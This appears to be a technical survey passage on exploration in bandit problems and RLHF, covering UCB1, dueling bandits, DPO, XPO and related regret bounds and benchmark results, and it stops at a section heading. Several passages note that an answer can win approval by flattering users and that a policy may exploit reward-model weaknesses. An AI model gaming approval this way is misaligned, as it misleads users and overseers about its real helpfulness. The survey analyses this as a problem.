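# Exploration under human feedback that can be gamed and approvals that must all be won

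## Bandits, regret and optimism

In a bandit problem, a learner picks one of K options of uncertain value in each of T rounds and sees feedback only on that option. Its goal is to do well over all the rounds together. Trying a doubtful option may reveal that it is better than it looked or waste the round. The literature calls this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

In *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári trace the study of bandit problems to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who thought it cruel to run a medical trial without shifting patients towards the drug that seemed to work. The name comes from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, after testing mice in a maze, tested people on a gambling machine with two levers. A slot machine is also called a "one-armed bandit", and many papers still call an option an "arm". Internet companies now use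 bandit methods to place adverts, recommend news and set up web pages, with clicks or purchases as the feedback.

An AI system that tries different ways of answering people and keeps to the ones they approve of faces a bandit problem, with human approval as the feedback. Under some simple rules, the average loss per round shrinks to zero, whatever the approval rates are. But people misjudge answers, an answer can win approval by flattering them, and some decisions need the consent of several people at once. How much of the guarantee still holds in these cases depends on what its proof assumes.

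### One system, two ways of answering

Suppose a system can answer questions in two ways. Option A is a short, direct answer and option B is a long, discursive one. After each answer, the user clicks "approve" or "reject". Users approve of A 70% of the time and B 50% of the time. The system will answer 10,000 questions and starts with no information about either rate.

The feedback is what the learner observes, here a 1 for an approval and a 0 for a rejection. An option's true value is how good it is by the standard the learner ought to serve, regardless of the feedback. Here, that standard might be whether the answer helped. For now, we assume approval matches helpfulness exactly, so A has a true value of 0.7 and B has 0.5.

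Regret is the total true value that the learner loses over T rounds by not having chosen the best option every time. As a formula,

regret = T × (true value of the best option) − expected sum of the true values of the options chosen.

Each choice of B adds 0.2 to the regret, the gap between the two options, and a choice of A adds nothing, so the regret is 0.2 times the expected number of times the system chooses B. Over 10,000 questions, a system that always answers in the long style has a regret of 2,000, and one that tosses a coin each time has a regret of 1,000. With more than two options, the regret is the sum of each option's gap times the expected number of times the learner chooses it. Nearly every proof in the field begins with this step because it reduces finding the loss to counting choices.

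Feedback regret is the same sum with expected feedback in place of true value. The distinction is unnecessary in most of the bandit literature, which treats the reward the learner sees as what matters. With human approval, the two sums can differ. Suppose long answers look thorough, so users approve of B 75% of the time although it still helps only half of them. A system that always chose B would then have a feedback regret of zero and a regret of 2,000.

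The usual test of a learning rule is whether its regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average loss per round goes to zero. A regret of √T is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. A learner with linear regret keeps making the same mistake at the same rate, however long it runs.

### Why the current favourite is not enough

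An obvious rule is to try each option once and then always take the one with the higher average so far. Kaufmann (2022) shows in *Multi-Armed Bandits* that this greedy rule has linear regret, and the example illustrates why. The first user to see a short answer (A) rejects it with probability 0.3, and the first user to see a long answer (B) approves it with probability 0.5. If both happen, A's average is 0 and B's is 1. B's average may fall later, but that one approval keeps it above 0, so the system never shows a short answer again, even though long answers are the worse option.

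This happens in 15% of runs, and in each of those runs the system loses 0.2 per round for 9,999 rounds. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.15 × 0.2 × 9,999, or about 300. The true figure is higher because the system can also get stuck more slowly. More important, this lower bound grows in proportion to T, reaching about 30,000 over a million rounds.

One repair is to choose at random in a fixed share of rounds, say 10%, and take the favourite in the rest. The system can no longer get stuck, but its regret keeps growing because half of the random choices fall on B. This adds at least 0.01 per round on average, or 100 over 10,000 rounds and 10,000 over a million. Shrinking the random share in proportion to 1/t, where t is the round number, fixes this if the designer knows how small the gap between the best option and the runner-up might be.

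Another repair is to test both options equally for a while and then commit to the winner. By Kaufmann's formula, a designer who knows that the gap is 0.2 and that there will be 10,000 rounds should test each option about 265 times, which keeps regret to at most about 63. This is a very good guarantee, but it relies on knowing the gap, which is more or less what the learner is supposed to find out. If the real rates were 70% and 65%, a system that tested each option 265 times would pick the wrong one roughly one time in nine and use it for all the remaining rounds.

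### Optimism as a rule for choosing

A better rule lets the amount of exploration depend on the data. Optimism means choosing as if each option were as good as the data plausibly allow. Lattimore and Szepesvári give the example of a traveller who can eat at a familiar chain or try the local food. An optimist with no evidence about the local food tries it, because it could be superb, and has a more realistic estimate after a few meals. A pessimist chooses as if each option were as bad as the data plausibly allow, and so eats at the chain every night.

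To turn this into a rule one needs a number for "as good as the data still plausibly allow". Hoeffding's inequality supplies it. Suppose the learner has tried an option n times, each piece of feedback lies between 0 and 1, and its expected value is μ. Then for any distance a,

probability that the average is at or below μ − a ≤ e^(−2na²),

and the same limit holds for averages at or above μ + a. With 100 tries, the chance that the average sits 0.1 or more below the mean is at most e^(−2), about 13.5%. With 400 tries it is at most e^(−8), about 0.03%. The inequality requires nothing else about the distribution, which is why one rule can serve for any approval rates.

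Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, run this backwards. They fix the chance of error they can tolerate after t rounds at t^(−4) and ask how wide a margin it requires. Setting e^(−2na²) equal to t^(−4) and solving for a gives √(2 ln t / n). The upper confidence bound (UCB) of an option, also called its index, is then

index = average feedback + √(2 ln t / n),

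where t is the number of rounds so far and n the number of times the learner has tried this option. The rule, which they name UCB1, is to try every option once and from then on always take the option with the highest index.

Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the system has given 850 short answers (A) with an average approval of 0.70 and 150 long ones (B) with an average of 0.50. The margins are about 0.13 for A and 0.30 for B. Adding each margin to its average gives A an index of 0.83 and B an index of 0.80, so the next answer is short. If the system had tried B only 120 times, with the same averages, B's index would have been 0.84 and the next answer would have been long.

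The margin shrinks each time the learner tries the option, because n grows. It grows slowly while the learner leaves the option alone, because ln t grows, so UCB never drops an option for good. In the unlucky start that ruined the greedy rule, A got one rejection and B got one approval. With UCB, even if every later user approves of B, A's index overtakes B's after six rounds and the system gives a second short answer in the seventh.

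### How often the worse option comes back

If every average sat exactly on its true rate, the system would go back to B only while B's margin was large enough to cover the gap, and B's margin falls with every try. The proof adds an allowance for luck. For B to be chosen in some round, its index has to be at least as high as A's, and that requires at least one of three things:

- A's average lies below 0.7 by at least A's margin (bad luck for A);
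- B's average lies above 0.5 by at least B's margin (good luck for B);
- twice B's margin is more than the gap of 0.2 (too few tries of B).

The system picks B only if at least one of the three conditions holds. Suppose none does. Without good luck, B's average is less than 0.5 plus the margin. B's index adds the margin again, and the margin is at most 0.1, so the index is less than 0.7. Without bad luck, A's index is more than 0.7, so the system picks A.

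For any fixed number of tries, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of each kind of luck to at most t^(−4). But the number of tries itself depends on earlier luck, so the inequality can't be applied directly. Auer and colleagues instead add up the probabilities for every combination of counts that could have arisen by round t. There are at most t² combinations, so the total for round t is at most 2/t². Summed over all rounds, this comes to π²/3, so luck accounts for at most about 3.3 choices of B on average, however long the system runs. The bound uses a fourth power so that the sum stays finite even after each term is multiplied by t².

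What remains is the case in which B has had too few tries. Twice the margin exceeds the gap only while 2√(2 ln T / n) > gap, and rearranging gives n < 8 ln T / gap². Hence the theorem: UCB1 chooses a worse option at most

8 ln T / gap² + 1 + π²/3

times on average. The count grows with the logarithm of T, and so does the regret, which is the count times the gap. For the running example, ln 10,000 is about 9.21 and the gap squared is 0.04, so the main term comes to about 1,842 choices of B. The regret is at most about 369, or less than 0.04 per question. In a run of a million questions the bound on the regret rises only to about 553, where the greedy rule's floor is 30,000.

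Because the gap is in the denominator, the formula allows more mistakes when the approval rates are closer. At rates of 70% and 69%, it permits more than 700,000 choices of B, far more than the 10,000 questions the system will answer. But each mistake then adds only 0.01 to the regret, so even 10,000 of them add only 100. For two options, the regret is therefore at most the smaller of gap × T and about 8 ln T / gap. These limits are equal at a gap of about 8.6 percentage points, where both are near 858. This is the hardest case for a system with 10,000 rounds, because the gap is large enough for mistakes to matter but still small enough to make them hard to detect.

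The same reasoning covers K options. For any threshold, the options whose gaps are below it together add at most threshold × T to the regret, and each option above it adds at most about 8 ln T / threshold. Choosing the threshold that balances the two amounts gives a regret bound of order √(KT log T), which doesn't depend on the gaps. Lattimore and Szepesvári add that no algorithm can guarantee better than order √(KT) on every problem of this kind, and that a more complicated version of UCB removes the extra logarithm.

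### Between 106 and 1,842

How good is a bound of 1,842? In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a limit in the other direction. As Kaufmann states it, any algorithm that does well whatever the rates happen to be must, for large T, choose a worse option at least about

ln T / KL

times, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the feedback of the worse option and that of the best. For yes/no feedback with approval rates p and q, the divergence is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). With p = 0.5 and q = 0.7 it comes to about 0.087, and 9.21 divided by 0.087 is about 106.

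The divergence measures how fast evidence accumulates. Suppose the system suspects that B's rate might be 70%, as good as A's. Each rejection of a long answer counts against the suspicion by a factor of 0.5/0.3, and each approval counts for it by a factor of 0.7/0.5. Users really approve of B half of the time, so the logarithms of these factors average 0.087 per try against the suspicion. A learner that must keep its chance of being wrong about B to about 1 in T needs evidence worth about ln T. Choosing the rounds cleverly doesn't change how much evidence one click provides. *Bandit theory part I* (2016) notes that the limit also holds beyond yes/no feedback.

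The 1,842 is an upper bound on the average number of times the system tries B, so neither number is a forecast. The bound behind it holds at every T and for every pair of rates with this gap. A rough calculation suggests that the real count is much lower. If the observed averages exactly matched the true rates, so that the system kept the two indices level, B would get about 310 tries in 10,000 rounds, for a regret of about 62. The bound is higher because the proof has to cover runs in which B's average is too high by a full margin, and because it doesn't count A's own margin.

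| Rounds | Ceiling from the UCB1 proof (main term) | Tries of B if averages equal true rates | Lai–Robbins floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,382 | 130 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 1,842 | 310 | 106 |
| 100,000 | 2,303 | 497 | 132 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,763 | 656 | 158 |

At 1,000 rounds the ceiling is higher than the number of rounds, so there the theorem is true and empty.

The bound behind the 106 is asymptotic. Lai and Robbins bounded the ratio of the number of times B is chosen to ln T as T goes to infinity, so an algorithm could choose B fewer than 106 times in 10,000 rounds without contradicting them. The bound also applies only to algorithms that perform well whichever option is better. *Multi-armed bandits and beyond* gives the simplest exception, a strategy that always selects the same option. A system hard-wired to give short answers has no regret in this example, but its regret would grow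 linearly if long answers were better.

Most of the difference between the two numbers comes from slack in this version of UCB. Auer and colleagues point out that the divergence is always at least 2 × gap². Here that minimum is 0.08 and the exact divergence is 0.087, so an analysis that uses only the gap could at best limit the choices of B to about 115. They give a more complicated rule, UCB2, whose main term can be made arbitrarily close to that figure. Kaufmann reports that later analyses reach it with the simple index and a margin half as wide.

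The width of the margin matters a good deal in practice. Auer and colleagues tested their rules on seven sets of yes/no options, with 100 runs of 100,000 rounds for each set. A variant whose margin depends on the observed variance, and is at most about a third as wide as the standard one, did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all the tests, although they could not prove a regret bound for it. A rule that explores at random with a falling probability did best in most tests when they tuned it for the problem, but its performance fell off quickly when they tuned it badly. Because the gap is normally not known in advance, there is good reason to prefer a confidence bound.

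Thompson sampling, which dates back to the 1933 article, keeps a probability distribution over each option's true success rate, draws a random number from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw. An option with few tries has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high, and the rule explores without adding an explicit margin for uncertainty.

Optimism does not always work, though. Lattimore and Szepesvári say it usually works when each choice gives feedback about the chosen option and none about the others. Where choosing an option gives no feedback about its quality, even sublinear regret may be impossible. Where one option carries information about the rest, an optimistic learner can go wrong by ignoring that information. For example, the system might have a third option of passing the question to an expert, which annoys the user but shows which style of answer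 was really better. An optimistic learner would drop that option once its poor approval rate became clear, even if using it a few more times would have prevented many later mistakes.

### From two options to a language model

A chatbot has far more than two possible answers, and they differ for every question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model on people's judgments in that situation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages.

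The developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers written by people. They then show annotators pairs of answers to the same question and record which one each annotator prefers. One of the survey's examples, from a dataset called PRISM, is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model names Jacob Zuma, another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds a warning to check recent sources, and the annotator prefers the latter. From many such judgments the developers fit a reward model, which is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. It gives every pair of question and answer a score, and the fitting makes the preferred answers score higher. (Comparisons of this kind carry different information from the plain approvals in the running example.)

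In the last stage they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers with high scores. The quantity they maximise is

expected score − τ × (Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the fine-tuned model),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to the model from the first stage, because otherwise it may drift towards answers that exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

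RLHF is often treated as a contextual bandit, in which the question is a context that the learner sees before choosing, the answer is the option it chooses, and each question is independent of the last. One could in principle run a separate bandit learner for each kind of question, but this would take many rounds. For one standard algorithm, Lattimore and Szepesvári calculate that the guarantee is uninformative until the number of rounds passes 4K ln K times the number of contexts, where K is the number of options. With two styles of answer and 10,000 kinds of question, that is about 55,000 rounds. Because contexts hardly ever repeat, RLHF instead uses a reward model, which generalises from the questions that annotators have judged to the ones they have not.

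Unlike UCB with its margin, the objective above adds no bonus for answers whose score is uncertain, and its penalty pulls the model towards what it already does. A developer who wants the model to explore has to build that in separately. But both methods rest on the more basic assumption that enough human judgments will reveal what is worth doing.

### What the proof takes for granted

Auer and colleagues remark that the theorem holds as long as feedback stays between 0 and 1 and the expected feedback on each option is always the same number, whatever has happened so far. The options need not be independent of one another, and even the feedback on a single option need not consist of independent draws. Applying the theorem to human approval relies on four premises.

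By Hoeffding's inequality, an option's average feedback approaches its expected feedback, so the proof limits feedback regret. The same limit applies to regret in true value if the feedback is unbiased, meaning that each option's approval rate equals its true value, or if the bias is the same for every option. More data will not correct a bias that favours one option, because the margin then shrinks around the wrong number.

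The feedback must be independent given the option, at least in the weak sense above. Once the system has chosen a long answer, earlier clicks and choices must not change the chance of approval. A thousand clicks from one user with a lasting dislike of long answers cannot replace clicks from a thousand users, because the first few predict the rest. The system's behaviour also must not change how users respond. If short answers today make people impatient with long ones tomorrow, the approval rates change as the system learns. Lattimore and Szepesvári rule out such effects at the start of their book and leave them to the wider theory of reinforcement learning.

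The stochastic bandit model assumes that clicks come from a fixed distribution, which nobody can influence to help a particular option win. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) drops this assumption. Its motivating example is a site that recommends restaurants, where a restaurant can offer discounts to earn better ratings and so be recommended more often. The paper therefore treats the true reward and the reward the learner observes as separate quantities.

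UCB also requires feedback that reflects one standard. It ranks options by a single average, which makes sense if there is one user, or many users who want the same thing. If one party approves of A 90% of the time and another 10%, while both approve of B half of the time, the averages are equal and the ranking does not reflect that one party almost always refuses A. A learner can instead maximize a measure that does, such as Nash welfare (the geometric mean of the parties' expected utilities). However, *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) proves that with N parties the regret then grows like T^((N−1)/N), which is faster than √T for three or more parties.

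## Exploring with pairwise comparisons

Developers who train language models usually ask people which of two answers is better instead of asking them to score each one. People use rating scales differently, so one annotator's 7 may be another's 5, but these differences don't affect comparisons. Most people also find comparing easier than scoring. However, a comparison doesn't show how good either answer is. If both are wrong, the annotator still has to pick one, and the label looks the same as if both were excellent.

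A dueling bandit is a bandit problem in which the learner picks two options each round and a person says which is better. Both options count towards the regret, since the person has to read both answers. Usually, an option's gap is defined as the probability that the best option beats it, minus one half, and the regret for a round is the average of the two options' gaps. Suppose users prefer a short answer (A) to a long one (B) 70% of the time. B's gap is then 0.2. The regret is 0.1 for showing A beside B, 0.2 for showing two long answers, and zero for showing two short ones.

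An ordinary bandit learner keeps learning about the best option whenever it picks it. In a duel, pairing the best option, A, with itself gives no information about how A compares with anything else, so every useful comparison of A with B adds regret. A system that compared A with B on all 10,000 questions would have a regret of 1,000. To keep its regret sublinear, it has to pair A with itself on a growing share of the questions.

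### Turning choices into values

To get from choices to values, nearly all of this work relies on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each option has a value r, and that the chance of preferring option a to option b is a logistic function of the difference:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A difference of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance of winning, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 5 gives it 99.3%. The 70% in the example corresponds to a difference of about 0.85. Adding the same number to every value changes none of these chances, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between values.

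The model places all options on one line, so it cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. A cycle can arise even when every user's ranking is consistent. Suppose a third of users rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If a developer fitted the Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison, it would give all three answers the same value and predict an even chance for every pair.

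One way to define the best option is as the Condorcet winner, which beats each of the others more than half of the time, but this example has none. Another is to look for a von Neumann winner, a lottery over the options that wins at least half of the time, on average, against any single option. One always exists, and in this example it picks each answer with probability 1/3. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the option with the highest value is always the Condorcet winner, so the two definitions agree.

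### A confidence bound for choices

UCB adds a margin to an option's average approval. Comparisons don't provide such an average, because an option's win rate depends on its opponents. The learner has to fit values to all the choices together and then work out how uncertain the fit is.

The linear case shows how, and Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse it in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*. Each answer to a question has d known features, which form a vector φ, and its value is θ · φ for an unknown vector θ of length at most B. For a language model, the features could be the numbers in its last hidden layer once it has processed the question and the answer. The learner estimates θ by maximum likelihood: it picks the θ that makes people's actual choices most probable, which means minimising

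− Σ ln σ(θ · (φ of the preferred answer − φ of the rejected answer)).

It builds a confidence set around this estimate, which contains the true θ with high probability. After n comparisons, the radius of the set is of order √(d/n) / γ, where γ = 1 / (2 + e^B + e^(−B)). The set is narrow in directions that past comparisons have tested and wide in the others. For example, if every pair so far consisted of a short answer and an equally polite long one, the data would give a good estimate of the value of length but no estimate of the value of politeness.

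The optimistic value of a policy is the highest value that any θ in the set gives it. Bai and colleagues show that this equals the estimated value plus a margin, which is large when the policy's answers have features that past comparisons cover poorly. In the special case where every answer has a feature of its own, they simplify the margin to 1/√(N + λ), where N is the number of times the answer has come up and λ is a constant. This has the same form as the margin in UCB. However, the simplification comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, and comparisons only give information about differences between answers. If an answer has come up 100 times against the same rival, its value relative to all the other answers is still uncertain.

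A learner that always takes the policy with the highest optimistic value has regret of order d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of options does not appear in this bound, which matters when the options are all the answers a chatbot could give. But the bound contains a factor of 1/γ, which is about 150 for B = 5 and about 22,000 for B = 10. The regret here counts only the loss of the policy that the learner optimises, whereas regret in a dueling bandit counts the loss of both answers shown.

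The learner must also decide which answers to pair. A comparison is informative if the answers differ in a direction where the data leave the value uncertain and neither answer is almost certain to win. One label provides p(1 − p) of statistical information about the difference in value, where p is the chance that the first answer wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.0066 for a difference of 5, so it takes about 38 labels at that difference to learn as much as from one even match.

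A natural rule is to discard every option that cannot be the best under any θ in the confidence set, then compare the two remaining options whose difference in value is most uncertain. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures this uncertainty without assuming that values are linear. The measure is the most that two candidate value functions can disagree about the new pair, relative to their disagreement about all the pairs people have already judged.

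### Why sampling from the current model is not enough

For language models, the theory usually starts from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It keeps the penalised RLHF objective described earlier. Write β for the weight of the penalty (τ above) and π_ref for the reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from the first stage. For any score r, the policy π that maximises the objective satisfies

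β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) = r(y) − V

for every answer y, where V is the highest penalised value attainable on that question. Every policy therefore has an implied score for each answer, up to a constant: the answers with high scores are the ones it gives more often than the reference model does. DPO puts these implied scores into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and trains the language model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model.

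In the online version, the developer samples two answers from the current model, asks which is better, retrains the model and repeats. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this passive exploration because anything new comes up only by chance. If the model nearly always writes long answers, nearly every pair has two long answers, and the developer learns almost nothing about what users think of short ones.

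Xie and colleagues prove that this can last a very long time even with just two options. For a reference model that rarely picks the better option, with constant probability every policy up to round ½ e^(1/(8β)) falls short of the best attainable value by at least 1/8. That is about 260 rounds for β = 0.02 and about 134,000 for β = 0.01. A weak penalty allows the model to move far from the reference model, but it doesn't make the model try options that the reference model rarely picks.

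### An optimistic term in the training loss

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round the developer samples one answer from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference model, and asks which is better. The next policy is the π that minimises

α Σ ln π(ỹ) − Σ ln σ( β ln[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β ln[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)] ),

where y₊ is the preferred answer in each pair, y₋ is the rejected one, and both sums run over all rounds so far.

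The second sum, with its minus sign, is the DPO loss, which is small when the policy's implied scores agree with people's choices. The weight β sets how far the policy must move from the reference model to express a given difference in value.

The first sum is the optimistic term. It falls as the policy makes the reference model's answers less likely, so minimising it moves probability towards answers that the reference model rarely gives. If the reference model writes long answers 99% of the time, a policy that does so only half the time lowers ln π(ỹ) for the long style from −0.01 to −0.69. This push continues until enough labels favour long answers that the DPO loss from neglecting them outweighs it. The coefficient α sets the strength of the push, and with α = 0 the method is nearly the same as online DPO.

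This amounts to optimism, even though the term contains no margin for uncertainty. In the equation for implied scores, a lower π(ỹ) goes with a higher V when the score r(ỹ) is fixed. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, the term therefore favours those that imply the highest attainable value, much as UCB favours the option with the highest plausible average.

Xie and colleagues bound the shortfall of the best policy found in T rounds. Leaving out some logarithms, the bound is of order

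(V_max + R_max) × e^(2R_max) × √(C_cov × ln|Π| / T),

where R_max is the range of the true values, V_max limits the size of the implied scores, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The coverability C_cov measures how much the candidates' answers vary. It is the smallest number c for which a single sampling distribution gives every answer at least 1/c of the probability that any candidate gives it. With two options it is at most 2, so the exponential wait in 1/β disappears.

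The theorem assumes that the best policy is among the candidates and that training finds the minimum of the loss. The second assumption may fail because the optimistic term makes the loss non-convex. Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as β shrinks, which is when exploration matters most.

### The cost of lopsided comparisons

The factor e^(2R_max) in this bound is a serious weakness. Xie and colleagues considered this exponential dependence on the reward range intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, and every earlier guarantee had it. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is avoidable.

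Pairwise comparisons can require many labels because a learner can only estimate chances of winning from them, and the logistic curve is nearly flat for large differences in reward. An answer whose reward is 8 higher than its opponent's loses about three comparisons in 10,000, and one whose reward is 10 higher loses about one in 20,000. Telling these two answers apart takes thousands of labels. Such large differences are common, for instance when a question has a single correct answer. Comparing every new answer with one from a weak reference model makes the problem worse, because the new answer keeps winning whether or not it is any good.

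Chen and colleagues change both the bonus and the opponent in their algorithm, SE-POPO. The bonus depends on the policy's predicted chance of beating the opponent's answer rather than on its predicted score. The opponent starts as the reference model, and after a fixed number of rounds the learner replaces it with the policy it has found and starts again. Even against a weak opponent, the learner can find a policy that is better by a constant amount, so about R_max stages are enough to produce a strong opponent. Near a strong opponent, the chance of winning rises steeply with value, so as long as an answer is better than the opponent's by no more than 1, its shortfall in value is at most 20 R_max times its shortfall in the chance of winning.

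SE-POPO needs on the order of d × R_max^7 / ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithms, to come within ε of the best value. The theorem assumes that chances of winning are linear in d features, although the analysis extends to a more general class. In the XPO bound, the number of comparisons for a given accuracy grows as e^(4R_max). At R_max = 5, this factor is about 485 million, while R_max^7 is 78,125. The seventh power is still steep, but it probably comes more from the method of proof than from the difficulty of the problem.

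### Which pair to compare

The choice of opponent matters more generally. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves lower bounds for XPO-style sampling and for a related method, Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO). VPO draws both answers from the current policy but measures optimism relative to a fixed calibration policy.

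Their example for VPO has three options, one with a value of 1 and two with a value of 0, and the calibration policy always picks the best one. Suppose the first comparison leaves out the best option. No label then compares the other two with it, so the optimistic fit gives them the highest values it can. VPO then draws both answers from these two options, so it learns nothing about how they compare with the best one. With probability at least 0.16, the policy stays at least 1/2 below the best attainable value until round ½ e^(r_max/β), where r_max is the largest value the fit allows. If r_max is 20 times β, that is more than 240 million rounds.

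XPO and another method, SELM, draw the second answer from the reference model, which avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose the reference model almost always gives a useless answer, and the two good answers differ in value by 2. Both good answers beat the useless one nearly every time, so the labels cannot show which is better. If the reference model gives each good answer with probability 1/κ, then with probability at least 1/64 the shortfall stays at 0.01 or more until round κ or round ½ e^(r_max), whichever comes first. This result is weaker than the one for VPO because the shortfall and the probability are both small. It still confirms that a fixed opponent can delay learning for exponentially long, whatever the strength of the bonus.

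Li and Yan's replacement compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so both answers improve as the policies do. It measures optimism relative to the current policy when choosing the next one. The regret is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is again the weight of the Kullback–Leibler penalty, and the other factors are polynomial in the reward range and the number of options. The exponent is 1/2 with no penalty, 0.502 at β = 0.01 and 2/3 at β = 1. Li and Yan cite values of 0.01 to 0.02 as the best reported for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. If the scores are on a comparable scale, regret at those values grows only slightly faster than √T.

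They conjecture, but have not proved, that no method can remove the exponential factors without a slower rate of this kind. The theorem also covers only a single question with a finite list of options, and one term in the bound grows with the square of the number of options. A language model can give so many different answers that the bound is too large to be useful, though the lesson about pairing is more likely to carry over.

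### Is the bonus optimistic at all?

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue more basically that the bonus in the theory behind SELM and VPO does not produce optimism. That bonus is the highest penalised value attainable under a candidate score. If the score is written as in DPO, as β ln(π/π_ref) without the constant, the expected score of π equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty cancels it, so the bonus is zero for every policy.

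With other penalties, the same formula can hinder exploration. If the penalty is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's, the bonus is largest when the policy equals the reference model. The bonus then pulls the policy back toward answers the reference model already tends to give.

The argument depends on leaving out the constant. VPO, as Li and Yan present it, fixes the constant by measuring scores against a calibration policy. If that policy is the reference model, what remains of the bonus after the cancellation is −β times the average of ln π(ỹ) over the reference model's answers, plus a number that does not depend on π. This is the optimistic term in XPO. Li and colleagues also find that XPO, SELM and VPO, as implemented, meet their condition for optimism. Their objection is therefore best read as a correction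 to the theory and a warning against applying the same method to other penalties.

The condition is that the bonus must push harder towards an answer the less often earlier policies gave it. In practice, Li and colleagues use the reference model in place of the earlier policies. Their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) satisfies the condition for a family of penalties. For the usual penalty, one version averages −π(y) over the reference model's answers, and another averages 1/π(y).

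Wu and colleagues extend the regret analysis to f-divergences, a still wider family. An f-divergence is the average of f(π/π_ref) over the reference model's answers, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x ln x gives the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty. One reason to want alternatives is that this penalty does not reliably stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward model. The theorem requires the derivative of f to be invertible and undefined at zero, which allows the forward and reverse Kullback–Leibler divergences but excludes total variation.

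For this class, Wu and colleagues prove regret of order log T with an optimistic bonus, again comparing answers from the current and previous policies. Two differences in setting make this rate look much better than Li and Yan's. Wu and colleagues take rewards between 0 and 1, so a factor exponential in the reward range is a modest constant. Their regret also counts the penalty, which rounds off the peak of the objective, so a small error in the estimated values adds regret proportional to the square of the error. Squared errors shrink roughly like 1/t, so their sum grows like log T. The bound is inversely proportional to the penalty weight, so it becomes useless as the weight goes to zero, where Li and Yan still have a √T bound.

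The choice of f changes the constant in the bound. Adding (x − 1)² to x ln x makes the bound tighter than for the usual penalty, and the forward divergence generally makes it looser. Wu and colleagues also propose a second algorithm that uses no bonus and samples more often where a small error in the score would change the policy most. In simulations with ten options and 25 features, it outperformed the optimistic algorithm. Greedy sampling, which does not explore deliberately, was also competitive, because the best policy under such a penalty is random and so tries many options.

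### What the bonuses gain in practice

Three of these papers report results for versions of Llama-3-8B, a small language model, trained for three rounds and tested on AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, a stronger model judges the answers, and the score is adjusted for their length.

| Experiment | DPO, no bonus | XPO | Later method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 27.33 | 29.35 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | 36.10 | 38.23 | 40.12 (SE-POPO) |
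| Li and colleagues | 25.72 | – | 24.90 to 28.27 (three versions of GEB) |

XPO's win rate is about two points higher than DPO's in both experiments that compare them, but Xie and colleagues warn that rerunning the training with a different random seed can change such win rates by three or four points. Most of the improvement also comes from training in repeated rounds, since their model scored 9.08 before the first round.

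Results on other tests are similarly close. On held-out questions, with the same judge as in training, Chen and colleagues report win rates of 73.33% for SE-POPO, 73.01% for XPO and 72.37% for DPO. In the corresponding test by Li and colleagues, XPO scored slightly below DPO on Llama-3-8B and slightly above it on a Mistral model, and the best version of GEB beat DPO by 1.9 and 2.6 points on the two models. The bonuses in XPO and SE-POPO also make answers somewhat longer. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the term that lowers the probability of sampled answers. The version of SE-POPO that was feasible for them to run omits a part that might have counteracted this effect.

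The clearest gain comes from a test that Li and colleagues designed to require exploration. They removed the mathematics problems that the model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts, leaving those it rarely answered correctly. A program checked the answers. After training, the DPO model solved 23.2% of the problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, within 16 attempts, and the GEB models solved between 28.2% and 29.5%. On OlympiadBench, another set of hard problems, the rate was 57.8% for the DPO model and between 64.6% and 65.8% for the GEB models. A bonus adds little when good answers are already common, because sampling from the current model finds them anyway.

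The labels in these experiments all came from a fixed reward model or preference model that chose between the answers, or from a program that checked them, and never from people. This suits the theorems, which all assume honest labels from one preference model. In that model, each answer has a single hidden value that is the same for every annotator in every round, and annotators disagree only by chance. Annotators who share a bias towards long answers violate this assumption, and so does anyone who deliberately flips labels.

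## Random and biased human feedback

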